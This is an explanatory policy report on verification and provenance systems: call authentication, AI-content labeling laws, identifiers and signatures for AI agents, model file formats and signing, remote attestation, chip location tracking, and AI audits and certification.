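American telephone companies have dealt with a similar chain for longer. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs the caller's number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The signature includes one of three attestation levels. The highest, A, means the company knows the customer and confirms their right to use the number. At the lowest, C, the company can confirm only where the call entered its network.

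Congress ordered the rapid introduction of STIR/SHAKEN in 2019. By May 2026, phone companies had been deploying it for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026), published by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies.

Many signatures still get lost because older parts of the telephone network don't use internet technology and can't carry them. A call loses its signature if it passes through even one of these parts. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* raises the suspicion that some companies deliberately route calls through them to hide that they signed the calls. TransNexus sells call authentication software and gathers its data from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

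In August 2026, 54.8 per cent of calls still had a signature when they arrived, up from 42.3 per cent in April, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026). The August share was the highest TransNexus had seen, but a rise that fast may partly reflect a change in which calls the data covered.

Signed calls get through much more reliably between large companies with modern networks. TNS (2025), which also sells services to phone companies, found that 84 per cent of calls between seven leading providers arrived signed and verified in the first half of 2025. TNS attributes much of the remaining weakness to smaller companies that haven't fully replaced their old equipment. Even if a mandate requires such a company to sign its calls, the signatures will still disappear until somebody pays for new equipment.

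A valid signature doesn't guarantee that a call is legitimate either. In August 2026, 1.6 per cent of calls with an A-level attestation were robocalls, compared with 3.2 per cent of all calls, so the attestation was informative but far from conclusive. TransNexus also found that the ten companies with the highest proportions of robocalls among their signed calls gave A-level attestations to 71 per cent of all the calls they signed. The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) proposes stricter attestation standards and measures to close loopholes.

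### What the new laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act now make some of the links compulsory for AI-generated media. The California Legislature delayed the start of its law from January to August 2026. The EU gave makers of existing AI systems four extra months, until 2 December 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The table shows the main duties.

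| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of generative AI systems | Mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU | Those who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Label them clearly | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Providers of generative AI systems open to the public | Add a hidden disclosure to images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to check for it | 2 August 2026 for systems with over a million monthly users, 30 September 2026 for others |
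| California | Platforms with more than 2 million users | Detect records, show them to users and not knowingly remove them | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Help to label genuine recordings | 1 January 2028 |

In the EU, a provider that fails to mark its output as AI-generated risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the documentation rules, according to figures in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. In *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission offered early signatories a place on a public list and promised to focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. This gives companies a reason to sign early, regardless of how many others do.

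Article 50 does not require social media platforms to preserve or display the marks on their users' posts. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can comply fully while someone who receives an image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The law covers the first link and part of the third, so it resembles the rules that led to software bills of materials few buyers read.

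California's law also covers platforms, where the audits found many labels missing. From January, a large platform must tell users whether an image has provenance data (information about its origin and history) and which AI system or camera made it. It must also let them inspect the details, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

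Platforms can still avoid preserving labels in some cases. The ban on removing records applies only to knowing removal and only "to the extent technically feasible". Platforms can also ignore any mark that neither complies nor works with a widely adopted standard. In September 2026 California therefore began to require AI companies to use marks that comply or work with such a standard, which closed a gap between the marks generators had to add and those platforms had to read. Neither law requires the maker of an ordinary image editor to keep a record intact.

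Indicator did both of its platform audits before these duties applied, so a third audit in early 2027 could be used to compare platforms before and after California's rule. If a platform shows labels to users everywhere, the comparison would also indicate whether one state's partial mandate can change a worldwide service.

### Objections

The most obvious weakness of labels is that people who want to deceive can delete the record, attack the watermark or choose a tool that adds neither. California has tried to reduce the supply of such tools by extending its law to small AI companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a company that learns a licensee has altered its AI system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using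 it. But companies don't have to look for violations, and they are unlikely to notice somebody running a modified open model at home. Labels will probably remain much better at identifying ordinary AI content than at catching fraud.

Labels can also be forged to make genuine media look AI-generated. The Assembly committee describes how someone could put a genuine photograph through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. A politician could then dismiss an embarrassing photograph as AI-generated. A signed record from the camera would help to refute this, but few photographs have one. Tools for checking labels are not yet reliable enough to settle such disputes. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

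Photographers may also object that a record could reveal where they were, which could endanger someone documenting abuses by the police or an army. California addresses this by separating information about the system from information about the person. Platforms don't have to keep or show personal information, and the checking tools generally can't reveal it without the person's express consent. These rules limit what Californian services disclose but can't stop someone elsewhere from reading personal details left in a file.

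Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that people who speak through AI voice tools because of conditions such as cerebral palsy could have their own words labeled as synthetic, which might also disclose their disability. California has exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

The hardest objection to answer comes from Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's law, who argued that visible labels lead people to treat everything unlabelled as authentic. Partly for this reason, the September changes dropped the duty to offer users a visible label and kept only the hidden one. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for people to recognise AI content. Both are right, and the danger Becker describes may grow as labels become common enough to rely on. Platforms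 must soon tell users whether an image has any provenance data, so they could display "origin unknown" on images without it instead of leaving a blank space that viewers may take as a sign of authenticity.

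## How do AI agents come to identify themselves to websites and services?

AI developers adopted a common way of connecting agents to tools within about a year. A common way for agents to identify themselves is spreading more slowly. The main reason is that identification mostly helps the websites an agent visits, and only if they check it, whereas connecting an agent to a tool makes the agent more useful straight away.

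### A protocol that was useful at once

Before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, a company that wanted its database to work with several AI models had to build a separate connection for each. AlgeriaTech News' *From Experimental Spec to Infrastructure Layer* explains that with MCP, the company builds one "server", a program that offers the database's functions in a standard format to any compatible agent. The first server was worth building even if only one agent could use it.

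Nevermined, which sells payment tools for AI agents, reports that downloads of MCP servers rose from 100,000 in November 2024 to over 8 million in April 2025. By March 2026, MCP's software kits had 97 million downloads a month. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so there are far fewer users than downloads, but growth was clearly fast.

MCP's developers added important security features only after the protocol had become popular. One was authorisation, which lets a server control what an agent may do. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, reports that MCP now works with OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving one program limited access to another. The developers also added a public registry, which listed 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026, according to gentic.news. A listing helps developers find a server but doesn't prove that it is secure. Doolpa's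 *Model Context Protocol Hits 97 Million Monthly Downloads (March 2026)* (2026) cites security researchers' warning that 66 per cent of community-built servers had critical vulnerabilities.

MCP therefore shows that a standard can pass its adoption threshold by offering a useful capability, but its security features came too late to benefit fully from that adoption. Developers who wanted the connection might well have accepted a compulsory security check, much as SSH's users accepted encryption. But a stricter first version might have spread more slowly, and nobody can tell by how much.

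### What an identifier would carry

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. The company that runs the system would issue the identifier and send it with the agent's requests. The identifier would link to the system card, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this agent or were created by it.

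A website that receives an agent's identifier needs protection against three kinds of fraud. Encryption can stop someone from altering the identifier on its way to the site, and digital signatures can stop someone from forging one in another company's name. To stop someone from attaching a genuine identifier to a different agent, the identifier has to be tied to the actual messages of the agent it was issued for. Even then, the site has to trust the company that issued it.

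Suppose an agent that recommends films malfunctions and floods several discussion forums with messages. Each forum can block the agent even if it has no identifier, but the agent can move on to another forum. If it has an identifier, the forums can report it to the company that runs it, which can see that all the complaints concern the same agent and shut it down.

Identifiers could also help trace crimes. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user's agent creates several sub-agents, which make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this by tracing internet addresses, in which case the identifiers would only save time. The scammer could also use an agent from a company that doesn't issue identifiers.

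To hold someone liable, investigators also need to connect the agent to a person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this link to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of the person or company behind an agent and reveal it only when necessary, such as in a legal case.

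An identifier could also carry safety certificates, but these can attract untrustworthy applicants. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with a well-known privacy seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. The company that issued the seal often hadn't checked the sites' privacy policies.

### Reasons to adopt an identifier

Chan and colleagues also consider how governments and websites could encourage the use of identifiers. A government could require banks to ask for one before an agent makes a large payment. A website could limit how many requests an agent can make without an identifier, or let agents that have one skip the puzzles that keep out bots. Chan and colleagues advise against requiring identifiers everywhere and would start with agents that move money or contact people.

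*Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests another reward, a separate channel for agents with simpler pages and higher limits. This was most attractive while agents struggled with pages designed for people, and the paper warned in 2025 that the advantage might not last. Consumer agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots now try to shop on ordinary websites, where their main difficulty is that the sites often block them.

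### How Web Bot Auth works

Cloudflare proposed a simpler form of identification, Web Bot Auth, in May 2025. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a secret signing key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent signs the name of the website it is visiting and the address of the public key, along with the times when the signature was made and will expire.
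3. The website, or a delivery network that handles its traffic, fetches the public key the first time it needs it and keeps a copy.
4. The website or network checks the signature, then allows, limits or blocks the request under its own rules.

Before Web Bot Auth, websites identified a bot mainly by the name it gave and the internet address it used. Anyone can copy a name, and many customers of a cloud company may use the same internet address over time. Web Bot Auth identifies an operator by the web address where it publishes its public key. The operator can replace the key without losing its reputation, because the new key appears at the same web address.

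Someone who copies a signature that covers only the website's name can reuse it on that site until it expires. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft recommends having signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If someone steals the key itself, the operator can remove it from the published address, but websites may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies.

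A valid signature proves only that somebody with the operator's key signed the request, not that the operator is honest or that a user authorised the agent's action. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

Most web requests have no signature. A website that receives an unsigned request is in much the same position as Bob with unsigned email, because the visitor could be a person, a harmless old bot or an attacker. Meunier and Major say that a website can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds for treating the request differently.

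Web Bot Auth also identifies a service, whereas Chan and colleagues want to identify each instance. If thousands of people use the same shopping agent and one of them commits fraud, a website that blocks the agent's operator shuts out everyone else too. In November 2026 Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID", which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

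### What signing agents get in return

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the clearest reward to agents that sign their requests. In November 2025, it announced that its web firewall would automatically allow verified agents through (AWS, 2025). CHEQ, which sells protection against bots, reports that Shopify gives authenticated bots higher request limits. The table shows what five large companies do.

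| Company | Signs or checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs | Signs requests from ChatGPT's agent |
| Google | Signs | Signs some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment |
| Amazon | Both | Signs web traffic from its platform for running agents, and lets verified agents through its firewall |
| Cloudflare | Checks | Verifies signatures across its network if the operator has registered |
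| Shopify | Checks | Gives authenticated bots higher limits and access to certain actions |

These rewards don't depend on how many other operators sign. If half of the websites an agent visits use delivery networks or firewalls that check signatures, its operator can benefit on those sites even if it is the first to sign. The system needs agents to sign and websites to check, but a few companies can do the checking for many websites, much as hosting companies turned on HTTPS for customers who did nothing.

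Those companies have commercial reasons to check signatures, because they sell protection from bots and their customers don't want to turn buyers away. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025. On the same day it started testing a service that lets websites charge AI companies for crawling their pages, which requires knowing whose crawler is visiting.

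Checking signatures is less useful while operators sign only some of their traffic. A website can't assume that an unsigned request labelled Google-Agent is fake, so Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep using the older checks as well.

Some websites block AI agents by accident, and others do it on purpose. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a July presentation to internet engineers, argued that users, agents and websites all want agents to succeed, but systems for blocking abuse get in the way. This applies to Walmart's site, where checks for human visitors accidentally stopped agents even though Walmart was a partner, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Amazon, however, deliberately blocked Muse from its shop.

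Signatures could solve Walmart's problem but not Muse's problem with Amazon. An operator that expects websites to reject its agent may prefer not to sign, because a signature makes the agent easier to block. Websites have reasons to reject some agents. Cloudflare argues in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) that websites bear most of the cost when agents cause disputed purchases or read articles without anyone seeing the advertisements. Cloudflare sells tools that address these problems, so it has an interest in emphasising them.

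### Agents that pay

Payment networks can offer an agent's operator a completed sale, which is more valuable than access to a page. In October 2025 Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to build schemes for shopping agents, using the same technology as Web Bot Auth. A shop that uses one of these schemes can check that an agent is recognised before accepting its payment. Mastercard's scheme later carried the first card payment by an AI agent in the Netherlands.

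Shops have a strong reason to check the identity of an agent that is buying something, because a disputed payment can cost them money. Visa and Mastercard already have relationships with banks and shops, so they don't have to build a network from scratch. But their schemes give little help to websites whose visitors only read. Card companies' earlier demand for HTTPS also did little for such sites.

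### A request that bots can ignore

Website owners can already tell each bot which pages it may fetch by publishing a file called robots.txt. This costs almost nothing, but *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) points out that the file expresses the owner's preferences without any means of enforcing them.

Large companies have made different choices about whether their agents follow a website's robots.txt file. If the file blocks ChatGPT-User, ChatGPT won't fetch the site's pages when a user asks, according to Search Engine Journal. Google-Agent doesn't follow the file, so site owners who want to keep it out need the kind of access controls they would use against a person.

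Because bots can give false names, it is also hard to measure how many comply with robots.txt. A website that catches a bot breaking its rules may blame the wrong company. If bots signed their requests, the website's owner could group the requests by verified operator and compare them with the rules. But this would measure only the operators that sign, and those that ignore robots.txt probably have the least reason to sign.

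### Standards that follow the products

Companies were using Web Bot Auth well before engineers agreed on a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group in October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was due to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operating guidance in August. But members had no clear view of the scope of their work at their first meeting, according to slides in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*. The group adopted its first draft only on 1 September 2026.

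Early adopters had to build on a design that was still changing. The draft now requires a different format for the field that points to the public key. Some systems still send the old format, so the draft allows websites to accept both.

The group's remit excludes identifying an agent's user, recording bots' reputations and authenticating agents to one another, so a complete system for assigning liability or tracing incidents will need other standards. *AI Identity* describes credentials that tie an agent to its human or corporate owner, and Cloudflare has announced a coalition to develop standards for agents that act on a user's behalf. Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed. Meta, Walmart and Stripe have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses. If these efforts produce incompatible systems, operators may wait to see which one becomes the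 standard.

### Who decides which agents to trust

Critics worry that a few network companies will decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are a good idea but objects that Cloudflare's programme lets the company both judge agents and control their access. IETF's *DRAFT Charter*, an early version of the working group's remit, warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved version asks the group to take care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks" and to address effects on the web's openness.

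The protocol has no central authority, as its supporters can point out. Any operator can publish a key on its own website, and any site can check it without asking Cloudflare. But Cloudflare requires operators to register before it counts their traffic as verified, so an unregistered agent with a valid signature may gain nothing on the sites that Cloudflare protects. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities, though they have to agree with one another more often because a website needs to work in every browser.

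Nottingham reports concerns that signing might eventually become compulsory in practice for every bot, which would make new bots harder to introduce and favour large companies over small developers. Websites would also find it easier to block tools that people rely on, including accessibility software.

The present system puts small developers at a disadvantage. A small operator usually rents its internet addresses from a cloud company. If it moves to new addresses, it loses the reputation attached to the old ones, and if another customer misuses a shared address, websites may block them both. A signature would let the operator keep its reputation wherever it ran its bot. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt. This would make signing cheap, but a new operator would still have to earn websites' trust.

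### Anonymous agents

Web Bot Auth deliberately reduces anonymity, and Meunier and Major say it is the wrong protocol for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. They recommend against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking. Giving each agent instance its own identifier would create a greater risk. Chan and colleagues warn that someone could steal the records linking these identifiers to users, or a government could demand those records. Companies might also use the identifiers to rank people and deny some of them service.

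*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that hides which bot is visiting a website. An organisation called an anchor first checks that a bot's operator meets its conditions, such as being a registered company, and gives the bot a signed endorsement. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the website that it has a valid endorsement without revealing anything else. The website gives the bot a credential that allows a limited number of requests.

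A website could use this system to limit each bot's traffic without learning who runs it. But it couldn't block a particular bot, link its visits to each other or audit its behaviour. If registration were cheap, an operator could also get around the limits by collecting several endorsements. Rescorla and Barnes accept these weaknesses because they want to make it harder for websites to discriminate between bots.

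A related project called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) has more powerful backers. Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, reports that Cloudflare is developing it with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge. A website that already knows a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could show other sites as evidence that the user isn't abusive.

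Both replies to the privacy objection make the objection about central control harder to answer. Cloudflare has argued that a system for limiting traffic cannot be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). Rescorla and Barnes's system needs anchors, and a bot's operator won't want to register with hundreds of them. Rescorla and Barnes think a large delivery network could act as its own anchor but a small website probably couldn't, because bots wouldn't bother to authenticate to it.

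## What would bring outside checks on AI models and hardware into general use?

A signed request can show a website which company runs an AI agent, but not which software the company uses or how carefully it tested the model. Outsiders can check some of this by examining the model's files, the machines that run it or the company's practices. So far, a check that also made models load faster has spread widely, while checks that mainly reassure other people have depended on defaults or laws for adoption.

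### A file format that can't hide a program

Developers usually share a model as a file of weights. For years most used pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer follows them when it opens the file. An attacker can add other instructions, for example to steal passwords, and these run before the user has tried the model.

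Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a short description of their layout, so there is nowhere to hide a program. It also loads faster. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a computer can map the numbers directly from disk and read only the ones it needs. The extra safety mainly protects people who download models from strangers, but anyone who switches gets faster loading, even if nobody else switches.

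Hugging Face also did much of the work of switching. It built a tool that anyone can use to convert any public model and send the owner a proposed change to approve. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 43,000 of these proposals and found that most developers ignored them. Many had probably stopped maintaining their models. As with HTTPS, making the change free and easy had little effect on inattentive owners.

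Few popular new models include pickle files, because safetensors is now the default on Hugging Face. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories (folders of model files) created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found them in 44.9 per cent of popular repositories of all ages in March 2025. The samples are too different to measure a decline, but they are consistent with new projects taking the default and old ones staying as they are. Some owners also keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors one for older software.

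The programs that load models could refuse unsafe files. Since late 2024, PyTorch, the main library for building models, has blocked any pickle instruction outside an approved list unless the user overrides the block. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 per cent had at least one model this loader would reject. Some libraries built on PyTorch turn the protection off so that their models keep working. Browser makers avoided similar resistance by waiting to enforce new rules until few sites would fail.

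### Signatures that few people check

A signature can show who made a model and whether somebody has altered its weights, which the Safetensors file format can't. The developer computes a fingerprint of every file in the model and signs the list. The downloader recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the signed list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, argues that developers who sign their models will earn more trust and a larger share of the market. But customers can reward a signature only if they check it. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue, yet checking signatures at download is still manual, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, a user who wants to verify a Granite model has to fetch the complete files,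 install a separate program and run a command that names IBM's signing identity. Users can skip these steps without affecting how well the model works.

Even a careful user may have no relevant signature to check. Many people run "quantized" models, compressed copies that store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Usually a third party makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the conversion and confirm that it produced the same file.

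If the third party also signed its copy, the signature would show who made the copy but not whether it faithfully reproduces the original model. Repeating the conversion and comparing the results is a stronger test, and it may soon be practical. Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four repositories and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Whoever makes the copies could record those settings with little effort.

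### What happened with software packages

Registries of ordinary software have tried several ways to get publishers to sign their packages. The table combines figures from *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) with a 2025 figure from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages.

| Registry and period | How publishers sign | Share signed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java), 2023 | Compulsory | 97.1% of files |
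| Docker Hub (containers), 2023 | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% of image versions |
| Hugging Face (AI models), 2023 | Optional | 0.1% of changes |
| PyPI (Python), 2015–2023 | Optional, with keys managed by hand | 1.2% of files |
| PyPI (Python), 2025 | Automatic for many projects | 17% of uploads |

PyPI's figure rose because it combined signing with something maintainers already wanted. Its "trusted publishing" system lets them release packages automatically without managing long-lived passwords. According to Sigstore, the project behind the signing technology, maintainers who use this system through the standard tools also produce an attestation, a signed record of where the package came from, with no keys to manage and no extra work.

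The 17 per cent figure counts uploads, so it gives most weight to projects that publish often. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) counted packages instead. Across four registries, including PyPI and npm (the main JavaScript registry), they found attestations on only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages, depending on the registry. As with safetensors, a new default doesn't reach projects that have stopped changing.

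When signing was compulsory, some software publishers adopted it in name only. Maven Central requires signatures, but about a quarter of those in 2023 failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the key, such as an expired one. Signing was optional on Docker Hub, where the built-in tool produced few signatures but no faulty ones.

Registry policy affected software signing much more than alarm about attacks did. Signing rates showed no discernible change after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest ever on a software supplier, but they fell on PyPI after the registry stopped encouraging signatures. The first signature also seems to be the main hurdle. On the registries where signing was optional, a project that had signed once was about 40 times as likely as average to sign a later file.

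Installation programs have only begun to use this evidence. In November 2025 pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, added an optional setting that refuses a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin. This partly solves Bob's problem with unsigned email, because a missing attestation is suspicious if the package's earlier releases had one.

In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested the setting on the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages. It blocked 16 packages, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. It could help with only 17.5 per cent of the packages that attackers had targeted, because the rest had no earlier evidence to compare. It flagged 17 malicious releases, but attackers could have got 15 of those past the check by adding evidence themselves.

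Waiting one day before installing any new release is a much simpler rule, and it did better. It would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed from past attacks. A company can adopt this rule without coordinating with others, but the rule works only if someone else discovers the attack during that day.

AI model hubs could sign models automatically. Google's Kaggle has tried a prototype that does this when a developer uploads a model, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. The program that loads the model would then have to check the signature automatically, as a browser checks a website's certificate.

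### Checking a service while it runs

Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives its files, so they can't check a signature on them. With remote attestation, hardware in the server takes a fingerprint of the running software and signs it with a key that the server's operator can't extract. The user's device can then compare that fingerprint with the one it expects.

Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in June 2024, around this method. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone:

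1. Apple publishes the fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public, append-only log, and releases the software for researchers to inspect.
2. A server's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running.
3. The iPhone checks that this software appears in the log.
4. If it does, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

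Apple's phones enforce the check, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. Apple could require it from the first day because it makes both the phones and the servers. Organisations that adopted SSH could likewise switch their clients and servers together. Apple pays for the system and benefits first, because it can advertise better privacy without waiting for any other company to join. An AI company that rents servers and reaches its customers through other companies' browsers would need those companies to cooperate.

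Attestation shows which software is running, but researchers still have to inspect that software to judge whether it is harmless. Apple encourages them with testing tools and rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Users also have to trust the hardware, which Apple designs itself. For AI safety, the most useful extension would be to include the model's weights in the signed statement. A customer could then confirm that the model answering a question is the same one that an outside tester examined.

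### Finding out where chips are

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where these chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows verification by inspections, company attestations or "pings".

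In a ping, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip sends back a signed reply. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing its key.

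*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the available methods for locating chips and favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". According to the report, location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and would mainly generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs.

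The American government would be the first to benefit from checks on where chips are, but chipmakers and their customers would have to do the work. An honest data centre gains little from proving where its chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that a chipmaker earns money from a chip wherever it ends up, so the checks may even reduce its sales. Voluntary tools are unlikely to be enough. Nvidia's software for monitoring groups of chips, Fleet Intelligence, is optional, and a smuggler wouldn't install it.

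If only some chips had the feature, investigators would not know whether a chip that doesn't respond is in China or just lacks the feature.

Chipmakers' main public objection is that chip-tracking technology is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement tracking. Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

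Trade associations also want proof that location checks work at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can provide that proof until chipmakers deploy the checks. CSET suggests letting each company choose its own method at first, testing the results, and only then deciding whether to require a particular one. Chrome also introduced its logging requirement in stages.

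The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that attackers could exploit the tracking feature itself. A trial period would help test this too, provided outside researchers could examine the system.

Congress had not decided on the bill by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of it, and senators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. In June, Huizenga (2026), the bill's sponsor in the House, proposed an amendment to have the government develop incentives for chipmakers across the industry to adopt such features.

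### Certificates for companies

Technical checks can't show whether a company assesses risks properly or acts on bad test results. Finding that out requires an audit of the company. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how staff deal with them. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it. The certificate applies to the company's procedures, so it doesn't mean that a particular model passed any safety test.

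IBM obtained this certification for its Granite models after a months-long external audit. In IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, an employee hopes the certificate will persuade businesses that they can rely on an open model. That is a reason to seek certification, but it doesn't show that buyers pay more for certified models or choose them more often. A better test would compare how often a seller wins similar bids before and after certification.

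Insurance could give the first adopter a more definite reward. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year to insure its AI products and an audit costs $80,000. A 20 per cent discount for certified companies would save it $100,000, so the audit would pay for itself even if no competitor had one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, is trying to build this link by combining audits and insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

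An insurer can afford such a discount only if certified companies cost it less in claims. AI agents are so new that insurers have had little time to find out whether this is true, so for now an insurer that offers the discount is betting on the standard. That bet is useful because it gives the insurer a reason to reject weak certificates, since it will have to pay for the resulting accidents.

### The Illinois audits

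Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and requires annual independent audits from January 2028. California and New York make large developers disclose their safety practices but don't require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

The audit requirement applies to developers of "frontier models" whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). As training methods improve, a developer could build an equally capable model while staying below this limit.

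The law covers all such developers, so paying for an audit doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage against large rivals. The penalties are small, though. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Even for the smallest company covered, a first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer may worry more about customers and investors learning that it failed.

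The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law. This is narrower than checking whether its models are safe, since a developer could follow a weak safety plan perfectly.

### Who chooses the auditor

The Illinois law requires an independent auditor, but the developer hires it. An auditor that reports serious failings may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. Developers with the most to hide have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor. This can lead to misleading certifications, like the privacy seals mentioned earlier.

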